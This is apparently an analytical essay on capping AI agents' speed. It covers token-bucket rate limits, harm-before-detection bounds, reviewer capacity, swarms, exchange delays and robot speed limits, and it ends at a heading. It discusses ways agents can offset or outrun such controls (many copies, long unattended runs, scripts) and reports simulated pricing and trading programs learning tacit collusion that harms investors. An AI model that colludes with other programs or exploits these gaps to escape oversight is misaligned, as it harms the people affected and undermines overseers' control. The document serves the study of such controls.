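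The model in Melee was poorly suited to this kind of uncertainty. It treated the opponent as part of the game instead of predicting what another player might decide. Training also pushed it to predict the average of the possible positions. If an opponent is equally likely to roll left or right, the average is in the middle, where the opponent won't be, and an attack aimed there may miss either way. Firoiu and colleagues suggest modelling the opponent's choices separately. The agent could then consider both possibilities, but it still couldn't predict which one the opponent will choose.

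Small errors also add up over a longer delay, since each prediction starts from the one before. A model that gets everything important right 97% of the time at each step is right about 83% of the time after six steps and about 76% after nine. Agents that plan further ahead also face this problem. Firoiu and colleagues warn that an agent searching for the best plan may settle on one that looks good only because of a mistake in the model.

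A designer could make prediction harder by using a delay longer than any human reaction. If the delay lasted minutes, people could also inspect pending actions and cancel them. A delay of 200 milliseconds is too short for that, because a person watching the agent needs about that long just to notice that something has happened.

An agent can also compensate by limiting its opponent's choices. Oh and colleagues point out that when one player in a fighting game attacks, the other has to fight back. They found that the aggressive agent gained almost nothing from training against a wider variety of opponents, and suggest that its constant attacks led to similar fights whatever the opponent's style. Attacking constantly may also have helped it against the professionals, since an opponent who is always defending has fewer ways to surprise it.

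## Software agents working through human-paced controls

Office software mostly waits for its user, so a reaction delay matters much less there than in a fighting game. An AI agent can operate this software by sending it commands directly or by using the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. Agents that work through the screen are called computer-use agents, and they are the closest thing in wide use to agents with a human-paced interface.

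### Working by screenshot and mouse

In a computer-use agent, a language model receives a screenshot and chooses the next clicks or keystrokes. The computer carries them out and sends back a new screenshot. Researchers often test these agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on an ordinary Linux desktop. After each attempt, a script inspects the machine to decide whether the agent did the task (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). When researchers first ran the test, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. By July 2026 the best agents scored above 85%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026).

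*OSWorld-Human* (2025) worked out an efficient human route through every task and compared 16 agents with it. Even the best agents needed significantly more steps than this route. Most of the delay came from the language model planning and checking its work.

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, timed newer agents on 50 of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to reason only a little, scored 90.8% and took 89.5 seconds per task on average. It responded about six times per task, or once every 15 seconds, and a single response could contain several clicks and keystrokes. (These scores include partial credit, so they are not exactly comparable with the human 72.36%.)

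One of their experiments comes close to an action cap. It allowed GPT-6 Astra, at a high reasoning setting, only one action per response. The model's score stayed at 91.6% even though it had not been trained under this restriction, but its average time rose from 127 seconds to 183.

In a typical set-up, the same agents also wait two to three seconds between an action and the next screenshot, about ten times as long as a human reaction takes. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this delay to at most 28 milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra took 99 seconds per task instead of 89.5. The screenshots now arrived before the software had finished responding. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, the agent received a screenshot without the window in it and requested another 5.8 seconds later. Models could probably learn to handle the faster connection, but it saves only about 12 seconds per task, so the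 usual delay slows them only slightly.

Extra thinking can also replace actions. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, from low to medium, it wrote more than twice as much text per task but needed 32.5 steps instead of 56. It finished in 268 seconds instead of 492, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At the low setting it had kept repeating actions that didn't work. The higher setting didn't help a newer Gemini model, which scored 91.6% on these tasks at both settings and took twice as long at medium.

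On longer tasks, an agent can act even more slowly and still keep up with a person. OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 professional tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. *Desktop-Delta Bench* reports that agents average about 318 tool calls, which are requests to the computer to do something. At one call every 18 seconds, an agent could finish such a task in the time a person takes. On a selection of these tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues measured GPT-6 Astra at 76.9% in about 21 minutes. OpenAI reports a slower result from its own simulations, 72.6% in about 40 minutes. Both times are well under the human time, although the agent left part of the work undone.

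### How large is one action?

Suppose an agent has to rename 500 files. If it uses the file manager, it has to click on each file, press a key to edit the name, type 20 characters and press Enter. That is 23 clicks and keystrokes per file, or 11,500 in all. At the typist's rate of ten a second, they take about 19 minutes. An agent that calls programs directly can send one 40-character command, and the computer renames all the files in under a second.

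But an agent limited to the screen can usually do this too. It can open a terminal, a window for typing commands, and type the same 40 characters in four seconds. Even without a terminal, it can use "Replace all" in a spreadsheet to change ten thousand cells with one click, or recalculate the sheet and set off millions of arithmetic operations. Office software has such functions because they save people work, so removing all of them would remove much of the reason to use a computer.

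An action in software therefore has no fixed size, and a cap must say what it counts. Aggarwal and colleagues, for instance, treat typing a piece of text as a single action, whatever its length. The script in the insurance office shows how much the choice matters. Suppose its 1,200 characters settle 3,000 simple claims, and a clerk settles 60 a day:

| What the cap counts | Total for the script | Assumed human pace | Time needed under the cap |
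|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | 1,200 | 10 a second | 2 minutes |
| Interface actions (type the text, press Enter) | 2 | 1 a second | 2 seconds |
| Claims settled | 3,000 | 60 a day | 50 working days |

Only the cap on claims holds the agent to the clerk's pace. It has to be enforced in the system that settles the claims, because the script works through that system and not through the keyboard. The office can set this cap because it knows that claims are the actions that matter. An agent with a wider job also sends emails, deletes files, changes code and signs up for services, and each of these has to be counted separately.

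The amount of work an agent does per instruction also varies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. A cap on the number of instructions an agent may take per hour would therefore restrict an expert's agent less than a beginner's.

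### How a rate limit works

Online services already limit how often a program may send them requests, commonly with a token bucket. The tokens are permits, not the pieces of text that a language model writes. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r per minute until it is full. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the next action has to wait. The agent can therefore take at most b + rt actions in any period of t minutes.

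Suppose the insurance office puts a bucket in front of its payment system, with b = 20 and r = 2, and the script tries to make 3,000 payments at once. Twenty go through immediately, and the rest follow at one every 30 seconds, so the last payment leaves almost 25 hours later. An office that wants no bursts can set b to 1. The size of the bucket limits bursts, as the short time windows in AlphaStar's cap do.

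Actions can also use different numbers of tokens. If each payment uses one token per dollar, the bucket limits how much money leaves per minute, whether the agent sends one large payment or a hundred small ones. This works well for payments because each has a dollar amount, but it is much harder to decide how many tokens an email should use.

### The most harm before anyone notices

A rate limit guarantees that the harm an agent does before anyone notices is at most

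rate × harm per action × time to detection.

With a token bucket, a full bucket raises the limit on harm slightly. If h is the most harm one action can do and T is the time until someone notices and stops the agent, the limit is h(b + rT), where b is the bucket's capacity and r is its refill rate.

Suppose the payment system refuses any payment above $500 and somebody checks the accounts every four hours. In the worst case, the agent starts making wrong payments just after a check and makes them as fast as it can. The office loses at most 500 × (20 + 2 × 240) = $250,000. With hourly checks, the maximum loss falls to $70,000. Without a rate limit, a program that makes 100 payments a second could lose $720 million in four hours, provided the office had that much money.

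This limit holds however clever the agent is. A brilliant agent might pick the worst possible payments, but it can't make more than the bucket allows or make any larger than $500. This guarantee, which few other controls offer, is the best argument for a speed cap.

However, the guarantee depends on an accurate figure for harm per action. If the office allows payments of any size, an agent limited to one payment a day can still empty the account with a single payment. One command can delete the only copy of a database, and one email can disclose every customer's medical history. When a single action can do more harm than the office can bear, no rate above zero is safe, so the office has to block that action or have a person approve it first.

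Nobody knows the most harm a general agent could do with a single action. A one-line change to a widely used program might do nothing, or it might reach a million computers in the next update and keep doing damage long after the agent has stopped. Programs the agent starts also keep running between its actions, at full machine speed unless they have limits of their own.

Time to detection isn't fixed either, because it depends on how much there is to check. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 settled claims a day, in order, while the agent settles 200. After five days and 1,000 claims, the agent starts getting every claim wrong. The reviewer reaches the first bad claim after ten days, and by then there are 1,000 of them. If the agent settles only 120 claims a day, the reviewer is one day behind when the mistakes begin and finds them after 120 bad claims. Slowing the agent by 40% has cut the damage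 by 88%. (Reading 100 claims picked at random each day would reveal this mistake on the first day at either speed. A mistake in one claim out of a thousand would be much easier to miss.)

Some people are much further behind than this reviewer. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the AI company's own staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In a commentary, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) gives the study's estimates for several departments, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, more than twice the number of hours in a week.

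For an engineer to read a week of the agents' output in one eight-hour day, a cap would have to cut that output to about a fiftieth. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of it is working notes and code that other programs can test. But the agents do little to point people to what matters. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compares them to children who ask for help as urgently with a juice box as with a bleeding finger.

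### Long runs without a person

An agent under a cap can make up for lost speed by stopping less often. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports from the Anthropic study that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, an agent works for 20 minutes of a 100-minute session. A cap that halves its speed adds 20 minutes, making the session only a fifth longer. If the agent never had to wait, it could work at a fifth of its normal speed and still finish in 100 minutes.

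This calculation assumes that the agent works equally well without the person's answers, but it shows how strongly developers would be tempted to let the agent carry on alone. Doing so can make up for a fairly strict speed cap, but it also removes the moments when somebody would have looked at the agent's work. Runs without a person were already getting longer before the study. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* reports that the average number of tool calls Claude Code made in a row without human input at Anthropic rose from roughly 10 to 21.

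How long an agent can usefully run alone depends on how often it makes serious mistakes. When OSWorld 2.0 came out, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of its tasks. If a task takes 318 calls and one serious mistake ruins it, an agent with a 0.5% chance of such a mistake on each call would succeed about 20% of the time. Halving that chance would raise the success rate to about 45%. The real failures were not spread so evenly across calls. They included forgetting a condition in the instructions and skipping a final check. An agent with time to spare under a speed cap could use it to do that check.

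### Many copies

An even simpler way to offset a speed cap is to run more copies of the agent. Restricting GPT-6 Astra to one action per response slowed it from 127 seconds per task to 183. Two restricted copies working on separate tasks would together finish a task every 92 seconds on average, faster than one unrestricted copy. A collective superintelligence would use this advantage on a far larger scale.

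Anthropic's staff already work with many agents each. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, the agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the full study. These figures measure hours, not results, and few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic. Still, capping each agent at a human pace would leave the average employee there with the equivalent of six assistants working at that pace. Capping their combined speed at one person's rate would require all the copies to share one token bucket, which would give each a sixth of that rate.

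Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, proposes limiting the number of agents directly by outlawing large swarms. Davenport argues that agents need a person in the loop to behave well, and that neither one person nor a group of people could keep track of more than a few agents, perhaps fewer than ten. A Google DeepMind paper that Davenport cites also treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing swarms, but it relies on agents to monitor each other and says that nobody yet knows how to make this work.

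Such a ban would restrict some achievements that a speed cap barely affects. For example, ten agents would need about ten years to solve the mathematics problem that OpenAI solved with 10,000 agents.

But Davenport's figure of ten is a guess, and counting agents is no easier than counting actions. One agent working ten times as fast can produce as much as ten. An agent can also start ordinary programs that nobody would call agents. Even nine agents running day and night work 1,512 hours a week, or about 38 agent-hours for each hour of a 40-hour working week, twice the ratio in Anthropic's research departments. A limit on the number of agents therefore needs a limit on their speed, and vice versa.

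A group of people could probably supervise a large swarm. Companies supervise thousands of employees by giving each manager a few people to watch. At one supervisor for every ten agents, a swarm of 10,000 would need 1,000 supervisors, plus managers for them. That would be expensive, and the rule would then limit agents per supervisor instead of agents in total. Hochstein describes a different approach at Anthropic, where agents sort other agents' requests or review their output. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that such "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions.

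### Work on which agents fall short of people

Most of these compensations assume that the agent does the job at least as well as a person. Agents now do so on short screen tasks, and the Anthropic study suggests that their code is also no worse than people's. The Korean summary reports that engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. But the engineers chose when to start using agents, so the study can't show that agents would do as well for everyone.

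Results from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, are much less favourable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two thirds of the criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six models, including two newer ones that led Epoch's index of general capability. None reached the staff standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt.

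GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on OSWorld and 65% on Epoch's tasks. The two tests use different scales, and only OSWorld has a script that can check the answer. Epoch's tasks require an agent to gather context and decide what is important, and extra speed does little to help with these.

Epoch did not test its models under a speed cap, but the effect of one can be worked out. When an agent's work is worse than a person's, its main advantages are speed and low cost, and a cap removes the speed. The clerk in the earlier example needs 20 minutes for a job of 100 steps, at two attempts per step. An agent that needs three attempts per step takes 30 minutes under the same cap of 10 attempts a minute. Without the cap, at 1,000 attempts a minute, it finishes in 18 seconds.

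Speed can also make up for poor quality when a person chooses among the results. Suppose 5% of an agent's research plans are good enough to use. If it writes 50 independent plans in the time a person takes to write two, there is a 92% chance that at least one is good enough. If a cap allows only two plans, the chance is just under 10%. Somebody still has to read the 50 plans and recognise a good one, so human attention limits this method as well.

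A better model would change these figures even if the cap stayed the same. If 60% of its plans met the standard, at least one of two plans would meet it 84% of the time, and the office would have to lower the cap to restrict the agent as much as before. But the lowest useful cap is one plan, and that plan would still succeed 60% of the time.

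## Financial exchanges that delay fast traders

Some trading programs on stock exchanges make money simply by reacting sooner than their rivals. A few exchanges slow these programs down, which tests a speed limit on automated agents when real money is at stake.

The delays are far too short to slow a program to human speed. IEX, a US exchange, delays orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), about 1/700 of an average person's reaction time. Unlike the rate limits on software agents, the delay doesn't restrict how many orders a program can send.

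### Racing for an outdated price

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a security and earns the spread, which is the difference between its two prices. It posts these offers, or quotes, on several exchanges. When the price moves on one exchange, the firm has to update its quotes on the others. In latency arbitrage, a faster trader can deal at the old price before the firm updates them.

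Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $50.00 on exchange B, and the price that buyers will pay on exchange A jumps to $50.04. News takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to Judge Rosenbaum (2026) in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*. A fast trader's order reaches B after 205 microseconds, ten microseconds before the market maker's cancellation. The trader buys the shares at $50.00, sells them on A at $50.04 and makes $40.

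Faster equipment would only partly protect the market maker. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame exchanges for processing orders one at a time. If five equally fast firms see the price jump and one of them owns the outdated quote, that firm's cancellation races the other four firms' orders to B, and one of those orders arrives first four times out of five. Market makers cover these losses by widening their spreads, so ordinary investors pay for them.

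Budish and colleagues measured how such opportunities changed between 2005 and 2011 by comparing a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 share index. The typical price gap between the two lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders had become about 14 times as fast, but the typical profit from each gap hardly changed, and speed only determined which trader got it.

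Ordinary market data record the winner of a race but not the losers, whose orders fail. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that include the failed orders. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data cover 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

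The average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest amount a price can move. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 0.005% of the value of all trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Ending them would reduce the cost of trading against market makers' quotes by 17%. They estimate a cost of around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, but they extrapolated that figure from one exchange in one autumn.

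### How IEX protects a quote

Every order sent to IEX passes through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Market makers' cancellations go through the same coil, so with the coil alone, a trader ten microseconds ahead of them would stay ahead. IEX's own software protects against this because it receives prices from other exchanges without the delay. When those prices show that a protected quote is about to become outdated, the software cancels it or changes its price.

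If the outdated quote in the example were on IEX and the software needed 250 microseconds to react, the race would end differently (times are in microseconds after the price jump):

| Event | Ordinary exchange | IEX |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange's software withdraws the old quote | – | 250 |
| Fast trader's order arrives | 205 | 555 |
| Market maker's cancellation arrives | 215 | 565 |

The delay works because it doesn't apply to everyone, and the same is true of a speed cap on AI agents. Slowing all agents equally leaves the fastest one ahead of the others, but it helps the people and programs that monitor them, provided the cap doesn't slow the monitors too.

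IEX's software acts during only a tiny part of the day. Rosenbaum cites figures from an earlier case about IEX's stock exchange, where the software detected an imminent price change during 0.007% of the trading day, or about 1.6 seconds in six and a half hours. In that time, 24% of trading took place. Ordinary investors can't time their orders that precisely, so this is good evidence that many of the orders came from traders racing to trade at old prices.

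### Auctions ten times a second

Budish and colleagues propose to remove the race altogether by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would:

- collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders;
- find the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer;
- carry out all the trades at that price, and keep the unfilled orders for the next auction.

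If the price on A jumps 30 milliseconds after a period begins on B, the market maker has almost 70 milliseconds to withdraw its offer, so a fast trader's lead of ten microseconds is worthless. The lead matters only if the jump comes so late that the fast trader's order makes it into the auction but the market maker's cancellation doesn't. With a period of 100,000 microseconds, that happens for about one price jump in 10,000.

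Even then, speed alone does not win the shares if several traders are fast. If one bids $50.02 for the 1,000 shares and another bids $50.03, the higher bidder gets them at a price between the two bids. The market maker then gets at least half of the four-cent gain. A slide presentation of the proposal, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, describes this as a change from competition on speed to competition on price.

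Investors would wait an average of a twentieth of a second for a trade, which hardly matters to a pension fund. The change would matter more to modern stock exchanges, which make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees, according to a16z crypto's introduction to a talk by Budish. An exchange that ended the race for speed would lose customers for its fastest connections. Taiwan's stock exchange moved in the opposite direction in 2020, replacing auctions every five seconds with continuous trading.

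### The record of exchange delays

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX as a stock exchange in June 2016. Within a year, according to WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown*, three other exchanges had applied to introduce similar delays or order types. One of them, NYSE American, planned to copy IEX's 350-microsecond delay. An analyst quoted in Markets Media's *Exchange Speed Bumps* (2017) was not sure the delay was a "must-have". NYSE American dropped it in 2019.

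IEX has lasted longer. *OCC Welcomes IEX to its Growing Roster of Participant Exchanges* (OCC, 2026) reports that IEX handled more than 4% of all US stock trading in the third quarter of 2026, and about 8.5% of the trading done on exchanges. These figures show that some traders like the delay, but not that it makes trading cheaper across the whole market.

A Canadian exchange provides less favourable evidence. In 2015, TSX Alpha began delaying incoming orders by a random one to three milliseconds, but market makers could avoid the delay by using a particular order type. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that this arrangement protected market makers on Alpha but raised trading costs across the Canadian market.

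Such a delay can hurt slow investors too. Suppose a pension fund needs 10,000 shares and its broker sends orders to five exchanges at once, including Alpha. The other four orders go through immediately, and market makers on Alpha see those trades while the fund's order there is still waiting. They withdraw their quotes, and the fund has to pay more for its remaining shares than the price available when it placed the order.

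Regulators have distinguished between kinds of delay. In 2020, the SEC rejected a plan by Cboe's EDGA exchange to delay only orders that trade against existing quotes. IEX's coil delays both sides equally. In September 2025, the SEC approved its use on a new exchange for options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a security at a set price. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that the SEC acknowledged the mechanism would directly benefit some market makers over other participants.

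Options create many more outdated quotes than shares do. US exchanges list around 11,000 equity securities, such as company shares, but about 1.5 million options. One change in a share price can force a market maker to update its prices for hundreds or thousands of options. Rosenbaum cites one firm that spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to faster traders, and another that left the business because of the cost of keeping up.

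Citadel Securities, a trading firm that handles about 30% of US trading in options on shares, asked a court to overturn the approval. Its lawyer argued that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Citadel also argued that ordinary investors might trade most heavily in the microseconds when prices move. IEX's data suggested that its software would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For certain options, the figure was up to 0.2%, or about 47 seconds.

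The court rejected Citadel's challenge on 29 May 2026, and IEX Options opened on 2 October. The ruling is weak evidence that the delay will work. The court only had to decide whether the SEC's reasoning was reasonable, and much of the SEC's evidence about options came from market makers who stood to gain. IEX had no trading data from its options exchange, which had not yet opened.

### Advantages that outlast the delay

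A 350-microsecond delay takes away an advantage that lasts less than 350 microseconds. If a program calculates from a company's accounts that its shares are worth $55 while they trade at $50, it loses almost nothing by buying them a fraction of a second later. A speed limit works when the gain comes from being first, but here it comes from better analysis.

Programs can also gain by learning not to compete, even when none is faster than the others. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms whose programs chose among 15 prices simultaneously in each period. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

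Each program used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. It kept a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run profit from charging price a when the two firms' previous prices were s. After each period, it updated one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much the next period's profit counts relative to this one's. With α = 0.15, an old estimate of 10 and a new result of 12 give an updated estimate of 10.3. At first the programs chose prices at random, and over time they relied increasingly on their tables.

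In the main experiment, the programs earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over normal competition. With three firms they earned 64%, and with four, 56%. To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13% from a typical starting price of 1.78. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, but the forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4%. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a rival, stayed close to competitive prices.

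Making firms change prices less often would barely weaken this incentive. The main experiment used δ = 0.95, which corresponds to one price change a year for a firm that discounts future profits by 5% a year. The extra profit fell to 16% when δ was 0.35, which would mean the same firm waiting about 20 years between price changes.

A speed limit could make collusion slower to learn. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods for their behavior to stabilize, but a simulation can run that many in a few seconds. Training in simulation doesn't fully prepare a program for a new rival, though. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with unfamiliar partners, the extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time. If relearning takes 80,000 periods, it would take 219 years for programs that change prices once a day,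 but just over two hours for programs that take part in ten auctions a second. A delay of microseconds wouldn't prevent this relearning, and Q-learning is an unusually slow method.

Calvano and colleagues caution that their model of shops doesn't carry over directly to financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders with private information about a security's value. Yang (2025), in discussion slides with the same title, describes the setting as a repeated, generalised version of Kyle's 1985 trading model. In that model, the market carries out all orders in a round together at one price, much like a batch auction, so nobody can profit by being first.

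A trader who knows that a share is underpriced has a reason to buy cautiously, because a large order pushes up the price and reveals the information. Several such traders earn more in total if they all hold back more than they would in competition. Dou and colleagues found that simulated traders learned to do this in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading, so the traders could tell from the price when someone had traded too aggressively, and they responded by trading aggressively themselves. This retaliation made holding back worthwhile, much as the threat of a price war did in the other experiment.

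The other way depended on a flaw in how the programs learned, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. When random trading is heavy, an aggressive order can lose money by bad luck. The program then stops placing such orders, so it never corrects its low estimate of them, even though they would be profitable on average. If a cautious order does well by luck, the program keeps using it and eventually corrects the estimate. All the programs therefore became too cautious, which raised their profits. Earlier versions of the paper called this "artificial stupidity", though not in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's sense. Here, making the programs worse at learning would not have protected other investors.

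Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. The objection is strongest for over-pruning. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices that firms maintain through rewards and punishments, and over-pruning involves neither. But other investors lose money whatever the behaviour is called. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked for a revised version of Dou and colleagues' paper. The paper's results come from simulations, so they can't show how often real trading programs behave this way.

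Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. An investigator could force a price cut, as in their experiment, and see whether the program punishes it. That test would miss over-pruning, because no punishment follows the price cut in that case. To detect over-pruning, the investigator would have to train the program further and check whether it could have earned more by trading aggressively.

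## Robots and driverless cars held to human speeds

Industrial robots slow down near people because a fast-moving arm can injure someone. These speed limits apply to physical movement, so they don't restrict how fast a robot's computer runs or how many commands it sends. Driverless cars obey the same speed limits as human drivers, so people and machines can be compared while moving at the same speed.

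### Why slow movement is safer

A robot arm's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy by three quarters. Slow movement also gives people time to get out of the way. An arm moving at 2.5 metres a second covers half a metre in 0.2 seconds, before an average person has reacted, but at 0.25 metres a second it takes two seconds.

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recommends that a robot move no faster than 250 millimetres a second while someone teaches it movements, because that person may have to stand within the arm's reach. It cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance rather than in normal operation.

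The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has the same limit. It was last revised in 2025 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the revision with the 2011 edition and reports that "reduced speed" still means at most 250 millimetres a second. A person may run the robot faster by hand only to check a program, and only while holding a switch that stops the robot when released. The revision also creates a class of small robots whose safety controls can meet a lower standard of reliability. To qualify, an arm must weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres a second.

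A robot can work faster than this near people if it stays far enough away to stop in time or if any contact would be mild enough. The 2025 revision made the formulas for the first method binding.

### Calculating a safe distance

The safe distance depends on how far the person and the robot can each move before the robot stops. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, explain the terms of the calculation. For a robot that brakes evenly, it comes to

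S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + v_r²/2a + C

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system needs to react, T_s is the time the robot needs to stop and a is its deceleration. C is a margin for errors in measurement and for how far a hand can reach before the sensors detect it. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 metres a second, or 2 metres a second when the person is within half a metre, according to Bricher and Müller's *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025).

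Suppose a robot reacts in 0.15 seconds, slows by 2.5 metres a second every second and needs a margin of 25 centimetres. Its moving parts have an effective mass of 20 kilograms, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second:

| | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the person walks | 0.88 m | 0.40 m |
| Distance the robot moves before braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.01 m |
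| Margin | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Safe distance | 1.48 m | 0.70 m |
| Kinetic energy | 10 joules | 0.6 joules |

Cutting a robot's speed to a quarter reduces its kinetic energy to a sixteenth but only halves the safe distance, because the person keeps walking towards the robot while it reacts and brakes. Even a barely moving robot would need to stay 49 centimetres from the person.

If the robot may touch people, its top speed depends on how much force the body can take. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the usual method, which treats the body as a spring. A spring of stiffness k stores F²/2k of energy when the force on it reaches F. Setting this equal to the energy of the impact gives a maximum speed of

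v = F/√(kμ), with μ = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h)

where m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. If both are 20 kilograms, the force limit is 200 newtons and the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, the robot may move at 0.4 metres a second. Padding that makes the contact a quarter as stiff would double the permitted speed. The standard gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body.

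A slow arm can still crush someone, because its motors may keep pushing after contact. OSHA describes an accident in which a robot pinned a worker against a post. The standard therefore sets separate limits for impacts, where the person can recoil, and for clamping, where they can't.

### What a slow robot can still do

These limits work well because the harm from a single contact, unlike the harm from a software agent's action, depends on things engineers can measure, such as speed, mass and force. But they cover only contact with the robot. A faulty brake part in a car is equally dangerous whether the robot arm that fitted it moved at 250 millimetres a second or ten times as fast. OSHA also warns that even small robots that look harmless can do very dangerous jobs.

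A speed limit also does not strictly limit how much work a robot does in a day. An arm that moves at 250 millimetres a second around the clock travels 21.6 kilometres a day. A factory can also let its robots run at full speed behind a fence and slow them only when someone comes near. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a real manufacturing task in which a system that adjusted the safe distance to the robot's movements added 11% to production time compared with never intervening.

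How much output a robot loses to safety limits depends heavily on how well it plans around people. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm that moved objects for just over four hours while a person came and went. With a standard controller, which could only slow down or stop on a fixed path, the arm completed 41 laps. With a controller that predicted the person's movements and could steer slightly off the path, it completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points along its route. With a third controller, which had no limit on its detours, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points.

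The second controller clearly compensated for the safety rule by using better prediction to recover most of the work lost to it. It may also have been riskier. In a test on a real arm, the robot sometimes kept moving towards a person who was already closer than the minimum distance, because it couldn't reverse quickly enough.

Better sensing can help too. Bricher and Müller cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15% by recognising separate parts of the body and adjusting the robot's speed to each. Himmelsbach and colleagues used thermal cameras to distinguish people from delivery vehicles. In their example, a robot moving at 2.5 metres a second has to keep 2.9 metres from a person, but would need to keep only 1.3 metres from a vehicle if it could ignore the vehicle's approach.

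Robots that walk are harder to keep at a safe distance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, and that it may be walking towards a nearby person. The ISO standard *Robotics* (2025) does not cover household robots, because it excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

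### Waymo's safety record

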